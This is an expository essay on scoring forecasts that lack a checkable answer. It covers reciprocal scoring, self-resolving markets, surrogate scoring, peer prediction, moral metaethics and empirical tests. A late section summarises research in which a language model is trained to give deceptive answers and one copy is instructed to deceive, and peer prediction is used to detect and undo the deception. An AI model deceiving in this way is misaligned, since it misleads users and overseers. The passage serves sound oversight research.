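Karger and colleagues also give a model in which forecasters work separately and get different estimates. Each estimate is right on average, and the forecasters have no shared starting opinion, so a forecaster's best guess of what the others found is her own estimate, and she reports it.

The result changes if the forecasters do share a starting opinion. Suppose everyone begins at 100 million, and each person's own research deserves as much weight as that figure. A forecaster whose research points to 200 million should believe 150 million. She expects the others' research to point to 150 million on average, which would leave them believing 125 million. If they report what they believe, she should report 125 million. But if they reason as she does, she should go lower still, until she reaches their shared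 starting figure of 100 million. A forecaster who also cares about being right won't go that far. If she and the others all care about accuracy as much as the prize, she reports about 133 million.

If probability forecasts are scored against another group's median, someone who believes an event has a 10% chance but expects that median to be 3% can expect a better score by reporting 3%. She might expect the lower median because she thinks the others are complacent, or because she knows something they don't.

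Karger and colleagues address the worry about complacency by recruiting "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Their good records also have to be common knowledge. As Astral Codex Ten points out, if a tournament includes many poor forecasters, the good ones will accurately predict the group's poor answer and report it.

The proposed remedy for private knowledge is large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But if each has a 1% chance, which may be more realistic for an article in a language that few of them read, the chance that they all miss it is 61%. Whoever finds it also has to persuade enough teammates to move the median.

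The preprint also discusses how two friends on different teams could cheat by agreeing on a number and skipping the research. To make this harder, organisers can hide who is on which team, use more than two teams, or compare each forecast with those of randomly chosen people on other teams. According to Astral Codex Ten, these measures probably wouldn't stop a determined cheat, but most tournaments are open to cheating and usually work anyway.

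### Markets that settle on their own last forecast

Reciprocal scoring penalises a forecaster for information that the other group lacks. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) avoid this by letting later forecasters see earlier forecasts.

Forecasters arrive one at a time, look at all the previous forecasts and state a probability. After each one, the market closes with some small fixed probability. The last forecast then plays the part of the outcome. If it is f, a report of r has the penalty

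−f ln r − (1 − f) ln(1 − r).

This is the cross-entropy from the second view, with the last forecast in place of the raters' shares. Each person earns the previous forecast's penalty minus her own, so repeating that forecast earns nothing.

A forecaster doesn't know f when she reports. As with the raters' shares, she does best by reporting the value she expects, as long as her report doesn't influence f.

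If the last forecaster knows everything she knows and more, she should expect the last forecast to equal her own present belief. Suppose she believes 0.7 and one more person will follow her, with an impression that is right 80% of the time. There is a 62% chance that this impression will be "true", which would raise the forecast to 0.903, and a 38% chance that it will be "false", which would lower it to 0.368. The average is

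0.62 × 0.903 + 0.38 × 0.368 = 0.70.

This holds for any further evidence. If she expected new evidence to raise her probability on average, she would already have a reason to raise it.

The argument fails if later forecasters don't see a forecaster's report. Suppose two people both start at 0.5 and have separate impressions that are each right 80% of the time. If the first person's impression is "true", she believes the probability is 0.8, but she expects the second person's forecast to average only 0.61, because the second person doesn't have her evidence. The argument also fails if later forecasters start from different priors or don't believe her.

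The opposite problem arises if they believe her too readily. Suppose a market stands at 0.5. Strong evidence would take a forecaster to 0.9, but hers is weak and takes her only to 0.6. If she claims 0.9, later forecasters will think she has strong evidence and raise their own forecasts. Cross-entropy is lower when two forecasts agree confidently than when they agree on something near one half, so she may gain from misleading them. If she is honest, she expects a penalty of 0.673. If she claims 0.9, and each later forecaster has an independent impression that is right 80% of the time, she expects the following:

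| Forecasters after her | Last forecast she expects | Her expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.436 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.575 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.669 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.745 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.933 |

A forecaster no longer gains from the lie when four or more people forecast after her, because their evidence outweighs it. So Srinivasan and colleagues score only forecasters who have at least a set number of people after them, and pay the rest a flat fee. Nobody knows when the market will close, so forecasters cannot tell beforehand whether they will be scored or get the fee. If the organiser sets the number at six and wants to score about 20 people, she closes the market with a probability of 1 in 26 after each forecast. Each forecaster then has a 21% chance of getting the flat fee.

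The number of later forecasters needed depends on how informative people's impressions are, which an organiser can only guess. Srinivasan and colleagues' formula implies that six are enough if every impression is right 80% of the time, but it gives nearly 2,000 if some impressions could be right only 55% of the time and others 95%. This is a worst-case bound, so a much smaller number might be enough, but the organiser has no simple way to find out what it is.

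Even then, honesty is only an equilibrium, and it requires forecasters to share a common prior and have evidence that is independent once the truth is fixed. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that ordinary prediction markets need much the same assumptions. They also note that independence may fail when gathering evidence takes effort and some people put in more effort than others.

Markets can also link forecasts when the outcome will be known, but only far in the future. Astral Codex Ten describes a reader's proposal for the question of whether America's economy will be larger than China's in 2100. Few people would tie up their money for that long, so a market could instead pay out according to a second market's probability in five years. The second would pay out according to a third, and so on until the last pays out on the actual result. Traders have the same reason to be honest, since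 they should expect the next market's probability to equal their own. The chain also relies on people trusting that someone will still be running these markets in the 2090s.

### Comparing the three

| | Surrogate scoring | Reciprocal scoring | Self-resolving market |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the organiser needs to know | Whether most of the claims are true | Who forecasts well | How informative people's evidence is |
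| Questions needed | Many similar ones | One | One |
| When honesty is best | Even if others lie, provided each treats every question alike | If she expects the others to reach her answer | If the others are honest and share her prior |
| Simplest way to collude | Agree on a cue that varies between questions | Agree on a number with a friend in the other group | Agree to follow an early forecast |

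Surrogate scoring has the strongest theoretical guarantee, but collusion can still defeat it. If 60% of the case descriptions are long, the forecasters can all report 1 for those and 0 for the rest, a strategy that also beat honesty under peer prediction. The organiser then estimates error rates of zero and gives everyone a perfect score. Liu and colleagues assume that forecasters don't coordinate in this way, and say that no mechanism can get honest forecasts without access to the truth if they can.

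Reciprocal scoring needs the fewest colluders, since two friends can be enough if they can control or predict the medians, or if the organiser compares individuals. A self-resolving market is harder for a pair to exploit because neither can know who will make the last forecast. When forecasters all give the same number, the first can still earn something, although Srinivasan and colleagues say that none of them do. If the market opens at 0.5 and everybody says 0.99, she earns 0.64 for improving on the opening forecast, which she could share with the others.

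Forecasters can also make the same mistake without colluding. Under surrogate or reciprocal scoring, as under peer prediction, a forecaster who alone has spotted the mistake expects a worse score for reporting what she knows than for repeating the mistake. In a self-resolving market, later forecasters do see her probability, but not her reasons, so she gains by being honest only if she expects them to move towards it.

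## Whether a moral or vague claim has a truth to score against

Surrogate scoring works only if a hidden truth explains why forecasters agree. Philosophers dispute whether a claim like "the lie was wrong" has such a truth. If it does, a forecast of 0.7 can be more or less accurate even though nobody will ever calculate its score. Otherwise, an organiser has to score the forecast against something else.

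### The accuracy argument

The proofs that proper scores reward honesty assumed that a forecaster's beliefs are probabilities. For example, her confidence that the lie was wrong and her confidence that it wasn't had to add up to 1. Probabilism is the claim that rational beliefs must obey the laws of probability. Older arguments for it showed that people who break these laws will accept bets that are sure to lose them money. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) gave a reason based on truth instead of money by scoring the beliefs themselves.

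To use Joyce's numbers, suppose someone believes to degree 0.6 that the lie was wrong and to degree 0.2 that it wasn't. We can add the Brier penalties for the two beliefs.

| Beliefs | Total penalty if the lie was wrong | Total penalty if it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The second pair of beliefs has a total penalty 0.02 lower in both cases. Any two such beliefs that don't add up to 1 can be improved in the same way. If they fall short by 2d, adding d to each lowers the total penalty by 2d², whether or not the lie was wrong.

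Plotting the two beliefs as a point, with the two possible truths at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), shows why. Beliefs that add up to 1 lie on the line through those corners. For any point off the line, the nearest point on the line is closer to both corners. With more claims, each corner is a consistent way for the claims to be true or false, and beliefs that obey the rules of probability fill the solid shape between the corners. Any point outside the shape is further from every corner than the nearest point in the shape is.

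The argument depends on how we measure distance from the truth. Under absolute differences, the two pairs in the table tie, with penalties of 0.6 and 1.4. If exactly one of three claims is true, then whichever one it is, someone who incoherently gives all three a degree of 0 gets a total penalty of 1, while someone who coherently gives each a third gets 1.33.

Joyce therefore set out six requirements for a measure of inaccuracy and proved that the argument works for any measure that meets them. Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, objects that two of the six are implausible and that the proof fails without them. Philosophers now more often assume a strictly proper score, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*. In 2009 Joel Predd and colleagues proved a result for any continuous, strictly proper score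 that adds up penalties claim by claim. For every incoherent set of beliefs, some coherent set of probabilities scores better in all possible cases, and nothing beats a coherent set in this way.

Coherent beliefs can still score badly, though. Someone who is certain that the lie wasn't wrong is coherent, but if it was wrong, her total penalty is 2, the worst possible.

### What a moral realist can say

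A moral realist thinks that moral claims are true or false regardless of what anyone thinks of them. She can use the accuracy argument unchanged, because it requires each claim to have a truth value but doesn't require anyone to know it. If a particular lie was wrong, someone who believed this to degree 0.9 was more accurate than someone who believed it to degree 0.6. Similarly, one guess about how many whales were alive in 1500 can be more accurate than another even if nobody knows the true number.

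Calibration can't replace a score against the truth. Someone who gives 0.5 to every moral claim and to its negation is perfectly calibrated whatever the moral truth is, since exactly half of those claims are true. Joyce rejects calibration as a measure of accuracy because of examples like this.

Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, finds a difficulty in applying the accuracy argument to moral claims. Many philosophers think that a general moral theory such as utilitarianism, if true, is true in every possible world. Being certain of it would then beat every other belief in every possible world, so the argument would seem to require certainty about a theory that nobody has proved. Vallinder replies that the argument should also cover cases that are possible for all we know. Following Anna Mahtani, he counts one set of beliefs as beating another only if it scores better under every interpretation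 of the non-logical words.

The problem with this reply is that if "wrong" and "permissible" can mean anything, both could apply to the same act. The argument would then give no grounds for criticising someone who believes to degree 0.6 that the lie was wrong and to degree 0.6 that it was permissible, unless the organiser first defined "permissible" as "not wrong".

Another assumption is that only accuracy ultimately matters in a belief. Some philosophers also want beliefs to fit the evidence. Vallinder cites Richard Pettigrew, who defended the accuracy argument in 2016 and replies that fitting the evidence is valuable because it serves accuracy. Vallinder sees no reason why this reply would work for ordinary facts but not for morality.

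A realist can also explain why near misses deserve credit on a graded scale. Suppose the lie's true rating is 4. Someone certain of a 5 and someone certain of a 1 are both certain of a falsehood. Joyce discusses a similar case, in which Copernicus thought the earth's orbit was a circle and Kepler thought it was an ellipse. Neither was exactly right, but Kepler's mistake supported many more true beliefs. The RPS gives credit in the same way. The person who said 5 is right about three of the four thresholds on the scale, and the person who said 1 is right about only one.

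Realism fits best with the views on which the recorded outcome stands in for the truth. A realist can appoint a judge and still say that the judge got it wrong. She can also make sense of surrogate scoring, because for her the "error rate" is how often the reference answers differ from the moral truth. But she can't work out that rate from realism alone.

Vallinder suggests that moral theories might have something like a track record. Jeremy Bentham argued from his utilitarianism for equal rights for women and for decriminalising homosexual acts. Immanuel Kant thought it permissible to kill children born out of wedlock. There is now wide agreement that Bentham was right about these things and Kant wrong. An organiser could test forecasters or judges on cases like these, scoring them against today's consensus, before trusting them on open ones. Vallinder warns that such examples may be cherry-picked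 and that present opinion isn't a perfect guide.

### Borderline claims

Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, describes Patchy, a colour swatch on the border between red and orange. "Patchy is red" seems neither plainly true nor plainly false. A lie that did very little harm might similarly be a borderline case of "wrong".

Williams asks how confident someone who knew everything would be in such a claim, and uses the answer as the claim's truth value. Theories of vagueness disagree about what the answer is. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the lie was clearly wrong, a 20% chance that it clearly wasn't, and a 50% chance that it is a borderline case. What she should believe depends on the theory:

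| What is true in a borderline case | "It was wrong" | "It wasn't wrong" | "It was wrong or it wasn't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim is half true | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| None of the claims is true | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| All of the claims are true | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Only the "or" claim is true | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 |

The last row comes from supervaluationism, which says that a vague word has several acceptable precise meanings and that a sentence is true if it is true under all of them. The lie counts as wrong under some precise meanings of "wrong" and not under others, but under every one it either was wrong or wasn't.

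Every number in the table is an expected truth value. Williams (2012), in *Gradational Accuracy and Nonclassical Semantics*, shows that the accuracy argument still works here: any set of beliefs that isn't a weighted average of the possible truth values does worse, in every case, than some set that is. The drawing explains this too, since it doesn't matter where the corners are. Molinari (2023), in *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*, reaches a related result with a different argument, for logics in which every truth value is 0 or 1.

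Adding corners can make beliefs that looked irrational defensible. If the lie might be neither wrong nor not wrong, there is a third corner at (0, 0). Joyce's 0.6 and 0.2 get a total penalty of 0.40 there, against 0.58 for 0.7 and 0.3, so the second pair no longer has the lower penalty in every case. An organiser who makes forecasters' answers add up to 1 assumes that this third case cannot occur.

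Tim Maudlin, writing about paradoxes such as "this sentence is not true", argues that a truth-value gap gives no guidance about what to believe. If he is right, a borderline claim has no truth value to score against, and the organiser should annul the question. The forecaster in the table should then report 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

### Half true, or equally likely to be true or false

Suppose a claim can be true to any degree v between 0 and 1, and a forecaster who reports r receives a penalty of (r − v)². Reporting the mean minimises expected squared error, so her best report is the degree of truth she expects. The philosopher Nicholas Smith identifies degrees of belief with expected truth values. *Degrees of belief, expected and actual* (2017) examines this thesis.

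A report of 0.5 can therefore reflect two different beliefs. One person is certain that "Patchy is red" is half true. Another hasn't seen the swatch and thinks the claim is equally likely to be wholly true or wholly false. Both do best by reporting 0.5, although only the person who hasn't seen the swatch would learn anything by looking at it.

An organiser can separate them by asking for a distribution over v and scoring it with the CRPS, the version of the RPS for continuous scales. The expected penalties are:

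| What she believes | If she reports "certainly half true" | If she reports "wholly true or wholly false, 50–50" |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly half true | 0 | 0.25 |
| Wholly true or wholly false, 50–50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Each of them now does best by saying what she thinks.

The organiser still needs a value for v. She could use the share of people who call the swatch red, which is the second view. But shares don't generally combine as degrees of truth should. Or she could ask a panel to rule on the degree, but it's hard to see what would make 0.62 a better ruling than 0.58.

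Borderline claims also cause errors in the version of surrogate scoring that treats every claim as true or false. Suppose 50% of claims are true, 30% borderline and 20% false, and the reference answers label 80%, 50% and 20% of them "true", respectively. The reference answers are then wrong for 20% of true claims and 20% of false ones, but the method's equations estimate these error rates at about 23% and 28%.

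### What moral uncertainty could be for an expressivist

Expressivists deny that moral statements describe the world. They hold that someone who says a lie was wrong is expressing a desire-like attitude, such as disapproval. Disapproval isn't true or false, so it isn't obvious what a 70% chance that the lie was wrong would mean.

Expressivists can't dismiss the question of how sure someone is of a moral judgement, because people clearly are more sure of some than others. In *Metaethical Implications*, a chapter of their 2020 book *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord distinguish certitude, how sure someone is, from importance, how much they think is at stake. A person may be almost certain that a white lie is slightly wrong and quite unsure whether abortion is seriously wrong. If disapproval varies only in strength, it can't represent both certitude and importance. The philosopher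 Michael Smith raised this problem, and expressivists have tried to solve it in several ways.

One answer was to identify certitude with how strongly someone is motivated to act on a judgement. Ridge once held this view but has since given it up. Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson object, among other things, that motivation, unlike certainty, doesn't seem to have a maximum. Without a maximum, there is nothing to set equal to 1, so strength of motivation can't be turned into a probability.

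In *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, Sepielli (2012) treats thinking that a lie was wrong as being "for" blaming the liar. How strongly someone is for blaming the liar gives her certitude, and how much blame she is for gives the importance. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, instead explains moral uncertainty by how far someone plans to adopt attitudes such as blame. *Attitudinal Ambivalence* describes an unsure person as having mixed attitudes towards the same act.

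People also compare their certainty about morality with their certainty about ordinary facts. *Quasi-realism and normative certitude* (2020) starts from the observation that we can be more or less certain about euthanasia, as we can about extraterrestrial life. If moral certitude is a desire-like attitude and factual certitude is a belief, the expressivist has to explain how they fit on one scale. Using a proper score for a list of moral and factual questions assumes that they do.

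Even if an expressivist finds an attitude with the right kind of degrees, she still has to explain why those degrees should obey the laws of probability. She can't use the accuracy argument, at least in its usual form, because it relies on measuring distance from the truth. Vallinder leaves the expressivist case open and refers to work by Julia Staffel, who published a 2019 paper on whether arguments for probabilism still work under an expressivist reading.

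The older betting argument may suit expressivists better. Suppose someone believes to degree 0.6 that the lie was wrong and to degree 0.2 that it wasn't. She should be willing to sell a $1 bet on the first claim for 60 cents and a $1 bet on the second for 20 cents. She then takes in 80 cents and pays out $1, however the bets are settled, as long as exactly one of them pays. Joyce quotes critics who say that losing money has nothing to do with whether a belief is true. An expressivist can accept this, since she wasn't trying to defend the attitude by its truth.

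But somebody still has to decide which bet pays. Many expressivists will say it is true that the lie was wrong, but for them this only repeats the disapproval. An expressivist organiser who scores forecasts against what she calls the truth is therefore scoring them by how closely they match her own attitudes. She can do this openly, as a ruling under the first view, but she can't say that a better judge would have come closer to an independent moral fact.

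Expressivism gives more support to the second view, because the share of people who disapprove of the lie is an ordinary fact that a survey can measure. It also suits peer prediction, which needs no moral truth. The blog post *Surprising Popularity* says that Prelec's method can be applied even to the morality of abortion, but that participants gain by coordinating on an answer, whether or not it is true. This should worry even an expressivist, who believes in no independent moral truth, because the answer people coordinate on may not express what any of them feel.

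A person's own considered values can also stand in for moral truth. The forum post *Moral uncertainty and moral realism are in tension* suggests that people who reject realism can be uncertain about their "idealized values", the values they would hold after moral reflection. A report of 0.7 might then mean a 70% chance that the forecaster herself would condemn the lie after a month's thought. Two forecasters could report 0.7 and 0.2 about the same lie and both be well informed, because each is predicting her own later verdict. The organiser would have to score each forecaster against her own verdict.

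### The standard of a community

For a relativist, "the lie was wrong" is true or false only relative to some standard, often that of a community. The forecaster's 0.7 then expresses ordinary uncertainty about whether the lie was wrong by that standard. The accuracy argument applies once the question specifies the community.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to one version of this idea, on which someone believes an act ought to be done if she believes it would be best by our actual shared preferences, whether or not she knows what those preferences are. He argues that anyone who knew her own beliefs could then never be morally uncertain. He prefers to define truth relative to a moral ordering, a ranking of better and worse, and to say that people have real beliefs about that ordering. A scoring rule would then have something to score moral beliefs against, but a survey of preferences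 would not reveal it.

Even under relativism, a community's standard and the spread of its members' opinions are different targets, so relativism does not by itself lead to the second view. Suppose the standard is whatever most members think, and a forecaster believes it equally likely that 45% or 65% of them condemn the lie. The forecaster should then assign a probability of 0.50 to the lie violating the standard and 0.55 to a randomly chosen member condemning it. If the standard is instead a religious code or a long-standing custom, most members might be mistaken about it, and the organiser needs a ruling from someone who knows it well. She can use the judgement distribution as the target only if she thinks the members' judgements make up the standard.

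Relativism also implies that moral reformers are bad forecasters. Someone in a slave-owning society who was sure that slavery was wrong would have scored badly against her community's standard. A realist can object that the score measured the wrong thing, but a relativist can do so only by scoring her against another community's standard, such as ours.

Many people are unsure which of these positions is right, and this affects what they should report. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that moral claims have truth values, and that if they do, there is a 90% chance that the lie was wrong. If the organiser promises to annul the question if there is no moral truth, she should report 0.90. If the organiser promises to resolve it No instead, she should report 0.54. But nobody can find out whether moral claims have truth values, so the organiser could never carry out either promise.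 If the question is about the verdict of a named judge or population, the organiser can record the outcome.

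## Whether agreement tracks the truth when it can be checked

Peer prediction and the schemes that score forecasts against other forecasts don't use the right answers, so they reward accuracy only if people's agreement tracks the truth. Moral questions may have no right answer, but questions about next month's oil price or the capital of Pennsylvania do, so researchers can use them to test whether agreement tracks the truth. They score people without using the answers, then check how well the scores match actual accuracy.

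### Predicting a panel instead of the outcome

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict other forecasters' answers, on 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021. Each person forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. For each quantity, they estimated five percentiles, from the 5th (a value they thought the outcome had a 5% chance of falling below) to the 95th.

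The researchers randomly divided people into three groups. In the first, the five people with the most accurate forecasts won $100 prizes. In the second, the same prizes went to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, they went to five people drawn by lot. The main measure was the squared error of each person's middle value, in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, so lower scores are better.

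| Group | People | Median error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lot | 433 | −0.34 | 0 |
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.18 |
| Prizes for matching the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.12 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.83 |

People who predicted the panel did about as well as people who predicted the outcome, and the small difference could easily be chance (p = 0.40). Both groups clearly beat the lottery group. This doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good, because the difference between their averages is 0.06 with a margin of error of about ±0.13, which is large compared with the 0.18 total benefit of paying for accuracy.

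On a second measure, which used all five values, people paid for accuracy did better (p = 0.03). But this measure adds up the squared distances between the five values and the outcome, so it is improper. A forecaster would do best to give her mean five times, as if she had no uncertainty. So we can't tell from this result which group described its uncertainty better.

The design also made the test easier than the situations reciprocal scoring is meant for. Lehmann points out that participants predicted the answers of a separate panel of experts, whereas the original idea was for two similar groups to predict each other's. Participants may have assumed that the panel would be close to the truth. The panel's prizes depended on real outcomes, so the scheme still rewarded accuracy indirectly. On a question about the next century, neither group would have that incentive.

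Two related studies had different results. Lehmann reports that Atanasov and colleagues (2025) scored forecasts of unlikely events against a combination of other people's forecasts, and that this improved accuracy as much as the Brier score did. Court and colleagues (2018) paid 167 people to come close to the median forecast of Australian films' box office takings. The participants beat random guessing, but they were much more accurate on other questions that the researchers scored against real takings. Those questions may have been easier.

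### Two teams with the same blind spot

The other study by Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring for its intended purpose. Twenty-two forecasters with strong records worked in two separate teams for two weeks in the summer of 2020. They forecast American Covid deaths for 2020 and 2021, both as things stood and under 13 policies or bundles of policies. They earned more the closer their forecasts were to the other team's median.

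The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between their estimates of deaths avoided in 2020 (1 would mean identical rankings). Nobody can check those estimates directly, but we can check the forecasts of total deaths. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

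The 2020 result was near the forecasters' 75th percentile, so it was not very surprising given their forecasts. The 2021 error was much larger, though part of it was bad luck, because nobody had yet found the Delta variant. Under the scheme, a forecaster who expected 350,000 deaths in 2021 would have earned less for saying so than for repeating the figure that turned out to be far too low.

The teams never communicated, but they drew on the same kinds of published models, clinical studies and news reports. That could produce strong agreement whether or not those sources were right. Later studies support some of the rankings and not others. One study of 114 European areas found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, as the forecasters had expected. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked above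 every other single policy. Karger and colleagues reply that their version was stricter than most American orders. The correlation of 0.83 doesn't show whether the forecasters were right, because it would be just as high if both teams had made the same mistake.

### Surrogate scores and real Brier scores

Surrogate scoring estimates how often other forecasters are wrong and corrects for those errors. Liu and colleagues applied it to 14 existing sets of human answers, then compared each person's surrogate score with their score against the true answers. Seven sets came from two large forecasting projects, and seven came from an MIT project on questions such as state capitals, trivia and the prices of artworks.

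Surrogate Brier scores matched the true ones well but far from perfectly, with a correlation above 0.8 in 9 of the 14 sets. The surrogate penalties were about 20% too low, so forecasters looked better than they were. Shared errors would have this effect, because a forecaster isn't penalised for a mistake that is also in the reference answer. Liu and colleagues suggest multiplying the scores by 1.25, which would correct the average without changing anyone's rank.

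Picking out the best individuals was harder. Of the people surrogate scoring placed in the top tenth, 40% were also in the top tenth by Brier score. That is four times the share expected from random selection, but an organiser who used surrogate scores to award prizes to the top tenth would still give most of them to the wrong people.

These results used each person's last forecast before a question closed, when the answer may have been nearly obvious. The correlations fell only slightly when the researchers used first forecasts instead. They fell further when each question had only four or five forecasts. In that case, scoring people against an adjusted average of the group's forecasts, a much simpler method, produced more very high correlations.

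The crowd's majority answer was correct on 86% to 96% of questions in the forecasting projects, but on only 58% to 76% in the MIT sets. This difference greatly affects any score based on agreement. Suppose an expert is right on 90% of questions, whatever the crowd thinks, while a follower repeats all the crowd's mistakes and adds her own on 15% of the questions the crowd gets right.

| Crowd is right on | Expert is right | Expert agrees with crowd | Follower is right | Follower agrees with crowd |
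|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of questions | 90% | 86% | 81% | 86% |
| 70% of questions | 90% | 66% | 60% | 90% |

With the better crowd, the expert and the follower tie on agreement although the expert is more accurate, and with the weaker crowd the follower scores far higher. Testing a score on questions that the crowd nearly always gets right is therefore a poor guide to how it will work where the crowd is often wrong.

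### Answers that are more popular than expected

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) tried to find the right answer even when most people get it wrong. As in Prelec's truth serum, they asked people to answer a question and predict how others would answer. They then chose the answer that was more popular than people had predicted.

Take the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It isn't, but it is the state's largest city, so many people say yes. Suppose 65% say yes and expect 80% of others to agree. The remaining 35% know that the capital is Harrisburg. They also know that this is a common mistake, so they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction is

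0.65 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.70 = 0.765.

Only 65% actually say yes, so "no" is more popular than predicted, and the method picks it. It works here because the people who know the answer can foresee the others' mistake, while the others don't know a better-informed minority exists.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy reported that their method made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting across the question sets that Liu and colleagues later reused. By a rough calculation, it still got around a quarter of the answers wrong.

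Later tests on questions about the future gave less impressive results. Rutchick and colleagues (2020) applied the method to football games, basketball games and the 2018 US midterm elections. It did slightly better than other ways of combining predictions when they used only people whose expertise they had tested. The weaker results are perhaps because nobody can know a future result in the way that some people know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania.

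The method can also treat a rumour as expert knowledge. Suppose 20% of people believe a false rumour that is spreading in private groups. They expect 20% of people to believe it, and everyone else expects 8%. The average prediction is about 10%, so the rumour is about twice as popular as predicted and the method selects it. The method can also fail when almost everyone agrees. If 95% of people give the right answer but the average prediction is 97%, the method selects the wrong answer.

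### A crowd of 376 people

*Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments* (Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) examines how much truth can be extracted from a crowd's answers alone. 376 people each gave a probability for the same 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true, with 20 seconds per claim. The researchers then tested ways of combining the answers. They didn't pay anyone for agreeing, so the experiment tests the premise behind the scoring schemes but not the schemes themselves.

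A method counted as right about a claim if its final probability fell on the correct side of one half.

| Method | Claims it got right |
|---|---|
| One person chosen at random | 62% |
| Majority vote | 70% |
| Average probability | 75% |
| Average on the log-odds scale | 77% |
| Model that also estimates each person's reliability | 83% |

The log-odds scale gives more weight to people who are nearly certain. The last method alternates between estimating which claims are true and estimating how each person tends to rate true and false claims, until the two sets of estimates are consistent with each other. It doesn't use the right answers, yet it did as well as a method that used 600 of them to estimate each person's rating habits.

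This is the best evidence here that patterns of agreement contain information about the truth. But the majority vote also shows how many errors people share. If each person had an independent 62% chance of being right about each claim, a majority of 101 people would be right more than 99% of the time. The real majority stayed near 70%, so most people were wrong about roughly three claims in ten, and asking more people doesn't correct those errors.

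Shared evidence also makes it hard to say how sure the crowd should be. Suppose 20 people each report 0.6. If each had independent evidence, and true and false claims were equally common, the combined probability would be 0.9997. If they had all relied on the same encyclopedia entry, it would still be 0.6. Stinson and colleagues found that methods that assume independence, including their best model, were overconfident, while simple averages were underconfident. They could correct this with about 100 checked claims. Without checked claims, they could often tell whether a claim was true, but not how confident to be in that answer.

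### Language models judged by a smaller one

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied peer prediction to language models. It used Schoenebeck and Yu's scheme, which scores a source's answer by how much it helps an expert predict another model's answer. The expert here is usually a smaller model, and it doesn't need to know which answer is right.

To test this in training, the researchers first trained Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Four copies of Llama, one with instructions to deceive, then answered questions from a pool of about 37,000. A much smaller model, with 135 million parameters, acted as the expert. The researchers paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and trained the damaged model on 120,000 such pairs to prefer the high-scoring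 answers. This restored most of the lost accuracy without an answer key.

Qiu and colleagues compared peer prediction with asking a model to judge the quality of each answer. Training on peer scores from the tiny expert worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge. A second set of experiments tested how well each method distinguishes honest models from deceptive ones. The judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues think this is because a weak expert can't solve the problem alone and has to rely on the source's answer, so a misleading answer does more damage to the expert's prediction.

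This result is promising for supervising systems stronger than any trusted judge, but it is better evidence that peer scores can undo deception than that they can identify the truth. Three of the four copies in the training experiment were honest, and all four were the same model. If Llama had learned something false, the honest copies would tend to repeat it, and each copy's answer would help the expert predict the others' answers. Peer scores could therefore restore what the model had already learned, but were unlikely to correct its errors. Consistent with this, the same training hardly changed models that hadn't first learned to deceive.

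An ordinary judge's scores tracked the correctness of individual answers better than peer prediction's scores did, if the judge was large enough. A 7-billion-parameter judge's scores had a correlation of 0.24 with correctness. The highest correlation for peer prediction was 0.19, using a half-billion-parameter expert, and the correlation was −0.16 using a 7-billion-parameter expert. Qiu and colleagues note that correlations with a yes-or-no measure are low even for good scores, but that doesn't explain the negative correlation.

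They got higher correlations by comparing average scores with average accuracy across whole subjects, but the results varied widely:

| Subject | Correlation between peer score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Science, technology and mathematics together | 0.66 |
| All other subjects together | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

In general knowledge, higher peer scores went with lower accuracy. Tests on mathematics alone would not have shown this.

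### Dropping the common prior

Qiu and colleagues suspect that the method works better in science because models' starting assumptions differ less there. The standard proof that no equilibrium scores higher than honest reporting assumes a common prior.

They prove a theorem that lets the priors differ, provided that participants and experts come at random from the same population and their probabilities don't differ without limit. A lie that exploits one expert's odd assumptions is then likely to fail with others. With enough participants and experts, honesty is approximately an equilibrium, so nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by departing from it. The number that suffices, for participants and experts alike, is

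16(I + L)/ε × ln[(I + L)/ε + A/δ].

Here, I limits how strongly one answer can affect the probability of another, L limits how far priors can differ, A is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Both limits are on the log scale, so L = 1 means that no two people's probabilities for an answer differ by more than a factor of about 2.7. With I and L both 1, five possible answers, ε of 0.1 and δ of 5%, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts.

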